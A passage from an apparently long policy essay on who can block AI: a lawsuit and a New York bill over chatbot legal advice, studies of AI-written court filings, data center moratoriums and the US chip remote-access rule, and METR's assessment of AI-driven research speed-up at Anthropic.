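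OpenAI asked the court in May to dismiss the suit. It argued that the insurer should pursue the people who misuse ChatGPT, according to Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026). It also argued that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and does not practice law, according to The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer's Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice* (2026). OpenAI added that a program that predicts words cannot have the knowledge or intent the other claims require. Kalish accuses the company of inconsistency, because it praises ChatGPT as a tool that improves access to justice. But a tool can be useful without intending anything. The insurer's better reply is that it is suing OpenAI, not ChatGPT, and that a company is responsible for how it designs and monitors its product.

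Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* also treats the dispute as one about product design. That approach would probably lead to a narrower result, such as a duty to make the chatbot warn users that a settled case is closed. But the insurer seeks $10 million in punitive damages and a permanent injunction against ChatGPT giving individuals legal advice, according to AI Law Wiki's *Nippon Life v OpenAI Foundation*. OpenAI could easily pay the money, but the injunction would turn the ban into a veto over a general-purpose chatbot, at least in Illinois.

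The case was still pending on October 9, 2026, and no ruling on OpenAI's request had been reported. Even a win for the insurer would not settle the question nationally, because the judge is applying Illinois law and other states define the practice of law differently.

### New York's chatbot bill

A New York bill, S7263, would create a new rule for chatbots, avoiding the argument over old statutes. In *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots*, the bill's sponsor, Gonzalez (2026), argues that a person who pretends to hold a license is already committing a crime, and that people should be able to sue when a chatbot does the same.

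The bill covers more than the "impersonating" of licensed professionals named in its title. Its text, as quoted by the law firm Dechert, would bar a chatbot from giving "any substantive response, information, or advice" that the licensing laws forbid an unlicensed person to give. An operator could therefore be sued even if its chatbot said it was not a lawyer before explaining how to answer an eviction notice. Bloomberg Government's *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) objects that courts would have to guess where lawful information ends and unlawful practice begins. That line is already unclear for humans, but a private right to sue would make the uncertainty much more expensive. The Consumer Technology Association, which represents more than 1,200 companies, also opposes the bill, according to Clark's *NY Chatbot Bill Drawing Tech Resistance* (2026).

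AGG's *Nationwide Wave Ahead?* reports that a Senate committee approved the bill unanimously on March 4, the day the Illinois suit began. The bill went to the Rules Committee on June 5, according to LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025), and has not become law. It will lapse at the end of 2026 unless the legislature passes it first. Here the status quo favors the AI companies, because ChatGPT already gives New Yorkers legal advice and its critics need a majority to change the law.

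### How many people use AI to sue

If the ban stopped AI legal help, few court filings should show signs of AI. Kalish writes that two studies found AI-flagged text in more than 18 percent of filings by pro se litigants (people without lawyers), but the studies' evidence is less direct than this description suggests.

Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, ran 200 randomly sampled federal civil complaints from each year between 2019 and 2026 through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI text. Pangram flagged 1.0 percent of complaints in 2023, 3.5 percent in 2024, 10.5 percent in 2025 and 18.0 percent in early 2026. Lawyers probably wrote most of the sampled complaints, because the archive they came from holds relatively few by people without lawyers. If people without lawyers use AI more than lawyers do, the flagged share of their complaints in early 2026 would be higher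 than 18 percent.

The detector flagged only one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, a false-positive rate of about 0.1 percent, assuming nobody was using AI to write complaints then. An earlier benchmark found that Pangram missed between 0.5 and 3.8 percent of AI texts. The small sample is a bigger source of uncertainty. With 200 complaints, a result of 18 percent is compatible with a true share of about 13 to 24 percent.

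Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that the benchmark did not use legal texts and that detectors often flag people writing in a second language. The 800 older complaints largely address the first objection with respect to false positives, but they address the second less well because lawyers wrote so many of them. Detectors also miss AI text that someone has reworded, so the true share could be higher.

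In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) studies 12,842 federal complaints about civil rights and various other statutes, all filed by people without lawyers. He ranks each complaint on three features of AI prose: even sentence lengths, a varied vocabulary and words that chatbots overuse. He flags complaints whose average rank is above the 75th percentile. Some people wrote that way before ChatGPT, so he subtracts the share of older complaints that the method also flags. The remaining increase is 13.9 percentage points among freely written complaints and 4.3 points among those on court forms. He cannot give an ordinary error rate because nobody knows which complaints AI wrote, but stricter and looser cutoffs put the 13.9-point figure between 10.3 and 15.4 points.

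More people are also suing without lawyers. Shah and Levy report that federal cases involving people without lawyers, excluding prisoners, rose from an average of 23,210 a year from 2005 to 2022 to 41,490 in 2025. Their share of cases rose from about 11 to 16.8 percent. Most of the increase came in simpler disputes, such as civil rights and consumer credit, with hardly any in patent or securities cases.

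AI may not explain all of the rise in self-representation. Georgetown Law also points to rising household debt and to federal agencies that stopped suing on the public's behalf in 2025. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) compares ordinary cases with prisoners' petitions in 89 federal districts and finds that self-representation rose 6.6 percentage points more in the ordinary cases. This helps to rule out changes that affected everyone who used the courts, but not credit card debt, because prisoners rarely file petitions over it.

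### New lawsuits or lost clients?

The ban might have moved legal work from lawyers to chatbots, or AI might have brought in people who would never have hired a lawyer. A model by Zhang and colleagues allows for both. In the model, someone with a claim can hire a lawyer, sue alone or give up, and chooses the option with the highest expected gain. Suppose a lawyer costs $10,000 and wins 60 percent of the time, while a person suing alone wins 20 percent of the time and spends $4,000 worth of effort on the paperwork. AI then cuts that effort by 90 percent, to $400.

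| Value of the claim | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Under $2,000 | Give up | Give up |
| $2,000 to about $16,700 | Give up | Sue alone |
| About $16,700 to $24,000 | Hire a lawyer | Sue alone |
| Over $24,000 | Hire a lawyer | Hire a lawyer |

If claims of every size are equally common, most of the people who sue alone in this example are new to the courts, but some would otherwise have hired a lawyer. In the federal data, the newcomers also seem to outnumber the clients lawyers lost. Shah and Levy found that filings by lawyers stayed roughly constant while filings by people without lawyers nearly doubled. Zhang and colleagues report that household spending on legal services has remained above its pre-pandemic trend. Lawyers may still have lost clients and replaced them with others, which would not show up in these totals.

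The ban has not stopped AI legal help, but it has influenced who provides it. It discourages companies that would build a legal product and take responsibility for its mistakes, and leaves people with general chatbots whose terms disclaim legal advice. It also still keeps software from representing anyone in court. Federal courts give only a limited picture of American civil litigation, because state and local courts handle more than 90 percent of the cases.

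### What lawyers may do with AI

Lawyers face fewer limits on using AI, as long as they take responsibility for the result. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which its House of Delegates approved on October 31, cover confidentiality, checking AI-assisted work, agents that can act on their own, and public-facing systems that might violate the ban. The association, a voluntary body, cannot discipline anyone, but courts may consult its guidance when they interpret their own rules.

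The New York State Bar Association's advice on fees may have the largest effect on adoption. The association told lawyers not to bill clients for time that AI saved or for time spent learning a new tool, according to Law360's *NY State Bar Says Attys Can't Bill Time Saved By AI*. If a lawyer charges $400 an hour for a contract that used to take five hours and now takes two, the bill falls from $2,000 to $800. The client gets the whole saving, and the lawyer earns less unless other work fills the three free hours. A flat fee of $1,500 would let both benefit, but the American Bar Association warned in 2024 that keeping the same flat fee for much quicker work may be unreasonable.

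Firms can also raise their rates. Zhang and colleagues report that revenue at the largest American firms grew 13 percent in 2025 although their billable hours barely changed. In their model, a firm that does not use AI itself does best with a markup of 1/λ over its costs, where λ is its clients' average sensitivity to price. If each extra dollar on the hourly rate drives away 0.2 percent of half the firm's work and 0.4 percent of the other half, λ is 0.003 and the best markup is $333 an hour. If cheaper firms then use AI to win the more price-sensitive work until it is a quarter of the firm's total, λ falls to 0.0025 and the best markup rises to $400, so the firm does less work at a higher price. The researchers, who work for a company that produces legal AI benchmarks, note that much of this shift began before generative AI.

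The Florida Bar is considering firmer limits on AI agents, according to *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines* (Robert, 2026). Under a proposed advisory opinion, agents should never take depositions, negotiate claims or do anything else that requires a lawyer's own judgment. Lawyers would also have to tell clients when they are talking to a program. An ethics committee is due to vote in the second week of December, and a final vote would probably follow in the spring.

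Current systems may not be ready for such work anyway. In an October 2026 test that Zhang and colleagues cite, the best model fully completed only about a quarter of a set of long legal tasks. But the Florida rule's "never" does not depend on performance, so even if agents became better negotiators than most lawyers, the work would remain reserved for lawyers until the bar changed its position.

### Places that opened the market

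In England and Wales, by contrast, anyone may sell ordinary legal advice. The Legal Services Act 2007 reserves only six activities, including conducting litigation and speaking in court, and it lets nonlawyers own law firms under license. In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates most lawyers there, approved Garfield.Law, a firm that uses AI to help small businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000. The regulator required the firm to get the client's approval for each step and did not let the system propose case law, where invented citations are a known danger. Named solicitors are accountable for the firm's work, and the firm must carry insurance.

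Arizona's supreme court abolished its restriction on nonlawyer ownership of law firms in January 2021 and now licenses such firms. It had approved more than 100 by 2025, including one owned by the accounting firm KPMG. Arizona still requires lawyers to do the legal work, so an AI company can own a firm but cannot replace its lawyers with software. An Arizona license does not entitle a firm to practice in other states.

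Utah went further by creating a sandbox for legal services in 2020, four years before the one that let Doctronic renew prescriptions. The state's supreme court runs it, so the same body that enforces the restriction can relax it. According to Butler, Utah judges a service by whether it is better than the "absolute nothing" that people currently have. Other states could write explicit rules for approved AI tools, or declare that the ban applies only to humans. The last option would be simplest, but states would lose the chance to require insurance or accuracy tests, which Garfield's approval shows a regulator can do.

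### False citations, hopeless suits and unmet need

For many people, it makes sense to compare AI legal advice with no legal help. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, reported in 2022 that low-income Americans got no help or not enough for 92 percent of their serious civil legal problems. The organization has an interest in showing a large need, but even if the true figure were half that, people would face millions of these problems without enough legal help.

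It is less clear that AI is reaching those people. Cohen-Sasson found that the share of self-represented plaintiffs who asked the court to waive its filing fee, a rough sign of poverty, fell from 42.3 to 35.9 percent after ChatGPT's release. Complaints flagged for AI use contained more legal citations than unflagged ones, but courts dismissed 61.1 percent of them, compared with 53.6 percent of the others. AI may produce weak complaints, or people with weak cases may be more likely to use it, and the study cannot distinguish between these explanations.

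Overall, results for people without lawyers have not worsened. Shah and Levy found that outright wins within six months of filing stayed below 1 percent of resolved cases, while settlements rose from about 20 to 23 percent. Because there were many more cases, the number of settlements more than doubled, from roughly 390 to over 900 a quarter. Some of those people presumably got money they would not otherwise have claimed, although a defendant may also settle a bad case because fighting it would cost more than settling.

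That cost is the strongest argument for some control. Licensing usually protects clients, but a hopeless lawsuit also harms the person on the other side. Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* describes a man who sued over the rights to single-letter web addresses and kept filing invented citations even after apologizing for them. The court dismissed his case and ordered him to pay $66,000 in legal fees, and he appealed. Courts have limited capacity to handle more cases like this. Shah and Levy found that early filings and orders in self-represented cases had risen 158 percent per court by mid-2025, while the number of judges has hardly changed in decades.

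Judges can punish people who file invented citations without banning the chatbot that produced them, as in the $66,000 order. But such penalties come after the other side has paid its lawyers, and someone with no money may never pay. Requiring legal chatbots to check citations against a court database would prevent some of the damage. It would not have helped much with Dela Torre's first motion, because the problem there was a settlement she had already signed.

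## Computing power: data center permits and chip export licenses

Unlike the rules on robotaxis or legal advice, permits for data centers and licenses to export advanced chips control what companies need to build AI. Training a model takes computing power, which requires buildings, electricity and chips. Institutions can limit access to these by refusing a permit or license.

### Who must agree to a data center

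Data centers are buildings full of computers, and the industry measures their capacity by the power they can draw. One gigawatt (GW) is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. A large data center in the United States usually needs several approvals:

1. The city or county must zone the land for this use and issue building permits.
2. The electric utility must agree to connect the site, usually after a study of whether the grid can carry the load. State regulators approve the utility's rates and often its new lines and power plants.
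3. State environmental agencies issue permits for stormwater during construction, for wastewater, and for air pollution from backup generators.
4. A site that generates its own power, typically with gas turbines, needs a more demanding air permit because the turbines run all year.

Any of these bodies can stop a site, but a developer rarely depends on a single site. Suppose a project needs five approvals and has an 80 percent chance of getting each. It will get all five only about a third of the time (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). A developer that tries four such sites still has about an 80 percent chance of getting at least one site fully approved. This assumes that decisions at different sites are independent, which is more realistic for sites under four different county boards than for four sites in a state whose governor has frozen permits.

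Developers request far more power than they will use. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that about 311 GW of the more than 410 GW requested from Texas's grid operator, ERCOT, would never become real capacity, according to 虎嗅网's *美国数据中心建设放缓恐慌被指误判* (2026), a Chinese article on the firm's findings. If many proposals are speculative, many of the projects that communities block would not have opened anyway.

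### Project Jupiter in New Mexico

Project Jupiter is a $165 billion data center campus planned for Doña Ana County, New Mexico. In September 2025 the county commission voted 4–1 to issue the project's industrial revenue bonds, which exempt the developers from most property tax. Days later, OpenAI and Oracle named the county as a site for Stargate, their data center program. The developers planned to generate their own electricity, mainly from natural gas, so they also needed air permits from the state.

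The campus was supposed to start operating in 2026. By June of that year, SemiAnalysis expected it to start in 2029 and attributed the delay to permits and compliance, 虎嗅网 reports. In September, Oracle took steps to protect itself from the cost of the delays. Davis and Olson (2026), in *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping*, name local opposition, permitting and trouble getting power as the causes. At the end of October, the project was about three years late, but nobody had canceled it.

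The county commission was the most obvious place for residents to stop Jupiter, but it had approved the project's bonds a year earlier, before the delay. It is hard to say how much of the delay the opponents caused, so a tracker could reasonably list Jupiter under either local opposition or power supply.

### Bills, water and noise

*More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that residents object to data centers' electricity and water use, noise, emissions, and the cost of new infrastructure. To see how a data center could raise household electricity bills, suppose a utility with 300,000 households builds lines and a power plant for one and must recover $60 million a year. If the data center pays 70 percent and households split the rest, each household pays $60 a year. If the developer drops out after the utility has built everything, and no other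 customer takes the power, each household pays $200 a year.

States can address concerns about electricity rates by making developers pay for infrastructure. South Dakota's governor signed laws in 2026 that require this of large data centers, according to Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs that tracks local opposition. Water is more complicated because use depends on the cooling system, and systems that evaporate less water often need more electricity. Noise from fans and generators mostly affects the nearest neighbors, who gain little from a statewide rule on electricity rates.

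These neighbors are the kind of small group that Olson expected to organize. But the developers are an even smaller group with more money. Construction unions generally side with the developers because a large campus employs electricians and pipefitters for years. Unlike the drivers who oppose robotaxis, these unions' members are paid to build AI infrastructure, regardless of how the software later affects other jobs.

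The federal government has also tried to speed up construction. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to shorten environmental reviews for large data centers and to make federal land available for them. The order's reach is limited because local governments control zoning and states issue most air and water permits. Federal policy could also change direction. Planetizen reported in November that some leading House Democrats wanted a national moratorium (see also McLaren 2026, *Data center cancellations double*).

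### From local moratoriums to state freezes

Local moratoriums, which temporarily pause new projects, were rare before 2026. Michael Bommarito's *Survey of Data Center Moratoria*, which Davis and Olson use, counted 173 new ones in June 2026, compared with 8 in June 2025. The total had passed 300 by October. By August, at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause construction, according to Aton's *Coming to a county near you* (2026).

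These pauses vary in scope. Seattle's city council voted unanimously on June 9 to freeze large new data centers after receiving more than 98,000 emails, while Sarasota County, Florida, halted only those of 50 megawatts or more, until at least July 2027. Iceotope's *Where the compute goes when the moratorium lands (part 1)* lists both examples and describes its tracker as a working list, not a census. Edmond, Oklahoma, will not accept rezoning or building permit applications for data centers until June 30, 2027. Greenwood reports that voters favored tighter controls in 46 of the 47 local ballot measures on data centers decided by November 4.

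State legislatures have done less. Lawmakers in 14 states proposed statewide moratoriums in early 2026, and Maine came within one House vote of passing one, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026*. SemiAnalysis estimates that Maine's ban would have affected less than 5 megawatts of planned capacity.

Governors can act faster because they direct the agencies that issue permits. In July, New York Governor Kathy Hochul paused environmental permits for larger data centers, which delayed nearly 1 GW of data center capacity. On October 9, Oregon expanded an earlier freeze on the use of state land to cover air and water-discharge permits. That freeze lasts until July 1, 2027.

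The most important freeze was in Texas, which accounts for close to 30 percent of the capacity that SemiAnalysis expects the country to add in 2028. Governor Greg Abbott had signed a 20-year tax exemption for large data centers in 2015 and called Texas the "epicenter of AI development" in November 2025. He changed his tone during his 2026 reelection campaign, as Mesa (2026), in *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win*, recounts:

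| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 30 | Abbott calls for banning AI data centers in rural neighborhoods and ending their tax break |
| August | He orders an audit of every data center seeking a grid connection and pauses approvals to power up large new ones |
| September 21 | He tells the state environmental agency to issue no permits for data centers |
| November 3 | He loses the election to Gina Hinojosa |
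| November 13 | His office tells the agency that ERCOT has finished gathering information |
| By November 16 | The agency is issuing permits again |

Hinojosa had called the pause a scam and predicted that Abbott would lift it the day after the election. It ended nine days later than she predicted. The environmental agency's part of the freeze lasted about eight weeks. Foxhall (2026) also reported the restart in *Texas officials resume environmental permits for data centers*.

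Texas's share of the 62 GW forecast for 2028 is about 18 GW. If developers would otherwise have finished this capacity evenly through the year, and every project slipped by eight weeks, about 2.8 GW would move into 2029, or 4 to 5 percent of the national total. The real effect should be smaller, because some projects already had their permits and others did not need them yet.

A longer freeze may still follow. Hinojosa takes office in January and has promised a moratorium until the legislature gives communities a voice, protects household bills and ends the tax incentives. The regular session runs from January 12 to May 31, 2027. *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026), published two days before the election, called a prolonged permit freeze in Texas the biggest risk to SemiAnalysis's forecast. Abbott's early restart gives developers a couple of months to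 obtain permits first, which could make a second freeze less disruptive.

Barkin and colleagues also studied 20 nominees for governor in states with large planned additions. Nine wanted a pause on construction and 11 wanted conditions, and the split was about even between the parties. The difference matters because a developer can usually meet a condition by paying for a grid upgrade, redesigning the cooling or negotiating with the community, but no offer will get it a permit from an agency that has stopped issuing them.

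### What the counts measure

Estimates of how much opposition has stopped vary widely, mainly because trackers count different things.

| Source | Period | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | January–March 2026 | Projects blocked or delayed by local opposition | 75 projects, $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | April–June 2026 | The same | 45 projects, $68 billion |
| Relae | July–September 2026 | Projects canceled after community pushback | 16 projects, $64 billion |
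| SemiAnalysis | October 2026 | Projects in moratorium areas that are likely to be late | 3 projects, 2.3 GW |

The second-quarter figures appear in TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). Data Center Watch combines blocked and delayed projects, and its public summary does not explain how it decides that opposition caused a delay. A project delayed in March may still be delayed in April, so adding the quarterly figures together could count it twice. Data Center Watch also sells reports on political risk, which gives it some incentive to find high levels of risk.

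Relae uses a narrower definition and counts 16 canceled projects, up from seven in the same quarter of 2025. McLaren reports that local governments formally denied seven of the 16 and stopped four with zoning bans, while developers withdrew the other five. Davis and Olson map 539 planned sites in the continental United States, so 16 cancellations are about 3 percent of the pipeline in one quarter. Losses at that rate would be serious if they continued for several years, unless developers replaced the canceled projects elsewhere.

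Dollar totals are harder to interpret because announced costs may or may not include the computers. Assuming a gigawatt of data center costs $12 billion without computers and $50 billion with them, Relae's $64 billion would represent more than 5 GW if developers had left the computers out of their announced costs, but less than 1.5 GW if they had included them. One very large project can also dominate the total. Project Jupiter alone would cost more than all 75 projects in Data Center Watch's first-quarter count.

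Counts of new rules can mislead too. *California cities pull the plug on data centers* (Ortiz, 2026) found at least 26 local measures in California since June, but that count includes resolutions as well as bans, and some of the measures had only been proposed.

SemiAnalysis checked whether a moratorium covered each project's site, the permit it still needed and the date it needed that permit. In September it estimated that 1.5 of roughly 20 GW in restricted areas faced a delay. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reports that by October the estimate was 2.3 of about 21 GW, excluding the Texas freeze. Most of the other projects already had legal protection or would not need the affected approval until after the pause expired.

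The same firm expects 38 GW to come online in 2027, so the delayed 2.3 GW is about 6 percent of a year's additions. The 38 GW is a forecast, but it does not depend entirely on future permits, because about three-quarters of the 33.8 GW due in the top 20 states that year is already under construction. *Datacenters 2027* (Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) identifies more than 24 GW at an advanced stage on 40 campuses. It also mentions the investor Brad Gerstner, who expected only about 25 GW in 2027. If he is right, the delayed capacity would still be only about 9 percent of the year's additions.

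The audit covers only proposed projects, so it misses restrictions that governments adopt before any developer arrives. Many governments now do this, according to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026). These rules delay nothing today, but they reduce the number of sites available for 2028 and later. Much of the capacity planned for 2028 is also more exposed, since developers have not started building most of it.

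### When a permit is not the bottleneck

Data centers were running late before most of the moratoriums began. According to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), the data firm Sightline Climate estimated in February 2026 that up to half of the world's projects due that year could face delays. Up to 11 GW of capacity showed no sign of construction, although building typically takes 12 to 18 months. The report listed limited power and scarce grid equipment as causes, as well as opposition.

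News outlets later claimed that half of the American capacity planned for 2026 faced delay or cancellation. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros, 2026) traced this claim to a Bloomberg article about dependence on Chinese electrical parts, so the original story was about equipment rather than local opposition. The paper also disputes the number. Sightline had found only 5 GW under construction in the United States, but satellite images showed that the two largest cloud companies alone were building more than that, according to 虎嗅网. SemiAnalysis changed its forecast for the capacity large technology companies would own at the end of 2026 by only 1 percent over six months.

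A data center opens when its slowest requirement is ready, so delays to different requirements do not simply add up. Suppose a site will have its permits in 12 months and its grid connection in 30. A six-month moratorium pushes the permits back to month 18 but does not delay the opening. If the developer instead avoids the wait for the grid by installing gas turbines that can run in 14 months, the same moratorium delays the opening from month 14 to month 18. The September freeze in Texas was more serious than the earlier audit of grid connections because it also stopped the air permits that companies needed to generate their own power.

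Ontiveros and colleagues suggest that the shortage may move from data centers to chips as construction accelerates. If it does, losing one site will reduce computing power only slightly, as long as the chips can go into another building. A shortage of buildings would reduce it more, though companies could serve fewer customers before they cut back on training. In that case, local vetoes might reduce the everyday use of AI more than its development.

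### The US rule on remote access to chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in other countries' data centers. On November 19, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that licenses such exports, put a rule into effect to stop much of this. The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) says the rule aims to undermine these companies' ability to train advanced models with American chips, whereas a state medical board that objects to an AI prescriber is not trying to limit model training.

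An exporter now needs a license to ship covered chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data center that provides significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip in 2023, performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second and so counts for about 16,000 units. The threshold is therefore

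12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 chips.

That is a small cluster for training. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 2,048 chips with about the same rating to train its V3 model in 2024. The rule counts data centers that work together over a network as one, so a provider cannot avoid it by splitting a large cluster across connected buildings. A Chinese company might still rent smaller amounts of computing power from several unconnected providers, but that would be more useful for answering customers' questions than for training one large model.

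Data centers that already supply such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops. It also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a high risk of diversion to China. It generally exempts American companies in those countries if the exporter reports the shipments.

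A developer who loses a zoning vote can try the next county, but the chip rule applies wherever the data center is. A customer can still get around the rule by hiding who owns it, smuggling chips or buying chips that the United States does not control. To prevent hidden ownership, the rule makes data centers and exporters check who owns their customers.

The executive branch can also change this veto without new legislation. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), whose title uses the administration's term for AI. The rule took effect before the public could comment, and it formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system from January 2025 that the government never enforced.

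### What Moonshot expects

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all remote access to advanced chips, according to unnamed sources in the *Business Times* article *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

The predicted delay to a Moonshot model is stronger evidence of an effect on capability than the rides Waymo cannot sell in New York. Lost rides could slow Waymo's research only by reducing its revenue, whereas Moonshot would lose machines it uses to build its models. If each release brought the same improvement as before, doubling the time between releases would halve the company's rate of progress.

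The longer gap between releases is still only an expectation. By early December the rule had been in effect for about two weeks. Existing providers had until February to get licenses, and the government may grant some of them. The sources may also have had reason to exaggerate, since a company that wants the rule relaxed benefits from describing serious harm. Moonshot could use more Chinese chips or find ways to train with less computing power. It might also release models less often but improve each one more, in which case it would lose less than the longer gap suggests.

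Slowing Moonshot would not necessarily slow the most advanced AI. American companies build the strongest models and can still buy the chips, perhaps including some that Chinese companies would otherwise have rented. The rule may therefore do more to widen the American lead than to delay the strongest models. Moonshot's release dates in 2027 will be better evidence of the rule's effect on the company than its forecast, especially if Chinese companies that train mostly on domestic chips keep releasing models at their usual pace.

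## AI research: who can stop work inside the laboratories

Data center permits and chip export licenses limit how many computers an AI company can get. Once the computers are running, the company decides what to do with them, and it can use its best model to help build a better one. In the United States no outside body has to approve that work. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI, requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but it does not require them to get permission before they train a model or use it in research.

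### The four instruments inside a laboratory

Software engineers and AI researchers generally do not need a license, so an AI system can do their work without intruding on a licensed profession's scope of practice. Organized professions have often sought licensing laws, but AI researchers are well paid and have had little reason to seek such a law to keep out competitors.

Payers have no say either. Medicare can decide whether a hospital recovers the cost of an AI scan, but a laboratory that uses its own model for research does not bill anyone and does not have to sell the model. Investors are the closest equivalent to payers because they fund the chips and salaries, but faster research usually makes the company more attractive to them.

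Few AI researchers belong to a union, but a union contract could in principle require their consent before a model took over part of their work, as the dockworkers' contract does for some cranes. Researchers have bargaining power for now because companies find them hard to replace. That power will shrink if models take over more of the research, so researchers would have to organize early.

Permits and export licenses affect only the supply of computing power. A county that refuses a permit for a new data center may reduce the number of experiments a company can run in 2028, but it has no authority over what the company runs on its existing machines.

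### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed public evidence on the speed of this work comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks (those with clear answers) about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Progress on these tasks may not carry over fully to messier work.

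METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time researchers at Anthropic for eleven weeks between mid-August and late October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR could not freely explore Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

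The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into a single scale. METR found that scores on this index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

This result depends heavily on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump in an otherwise unchanged pace. An institution that monitors only public models could therefore miss the acceleration.

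The estimate also depends on the method. Other analyses of the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR says the drop could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. METR still estimates about 2 overall, but would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

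METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration at Anthropic. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, for example, it would be about 1.2 times the earlier pace without AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, although other factors probably contributed in late 2025. People still do the most important work. According to Bot Mutiny, METR reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the central parts of model training on its own, but that researchers saw "signs of life."

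Outsiders cannot check the 80 percent figure. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. This is one of the most important conclusions, but it is especially hard to evaluate without the redacted analysis. Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information "could accelerate other AI developers." That is plausible, since details that would persuade a skeptic could also help a competitor.

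Midway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety. METR could tell the public about such decisions but could not reverse them, and it acknowledges that criticizing redactions might lead companies to deny it access in the future. METR had much less power than a licensing board, which can refuse to approve an applicant who withholds evidence.

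### How much faster the researchers are working

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why doubling the speed of progress requires making researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

AI capability improves because companies use more computing power for training and because better algorithms get more out of each unit of it. Suppose algorithms supplied a share s of the earlier progress, and computing power keeps growing as before. To double overall progress, algorithms must improve faster by a factor of

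1 + 1/s.

The factor is 3 if s is one half and 2.5 if s is two thirds. Cotra estimates about 2.5 to 3, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Better algorithms in turn take both labor and experiments. In a simple model where labor and computing power for experiments matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of each. With the same computers, doubling or tripling that rate takes four to nine times as much labor. Cotra raises today's figure to about ten times because researchers have already found the easier improvements. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, which is consistent with Cotra's estimate, though people sometimes misjudge their own productivity.

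If Cotra's model is roughly right, a shortage of computing power already cancels out most of the benefit of making researchers faster. The institutions that control chips and data centers would then influence AI research more than their formal role suggests, even though none of them reviews the research.

### Management as the main veto player

Every training run at Anthropic needs management's agreement, so management is a veto player for the company's research. It is not a veto player for AI progress as a whole, because OpenAI and Google can train their own models without Anthropic's agreement.

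Anthropic sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration of progress in its safety policy. Cotra describes it as the point where the company observes or expects progress to be twice as fast as the highest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic also judges whether it has reached that point.

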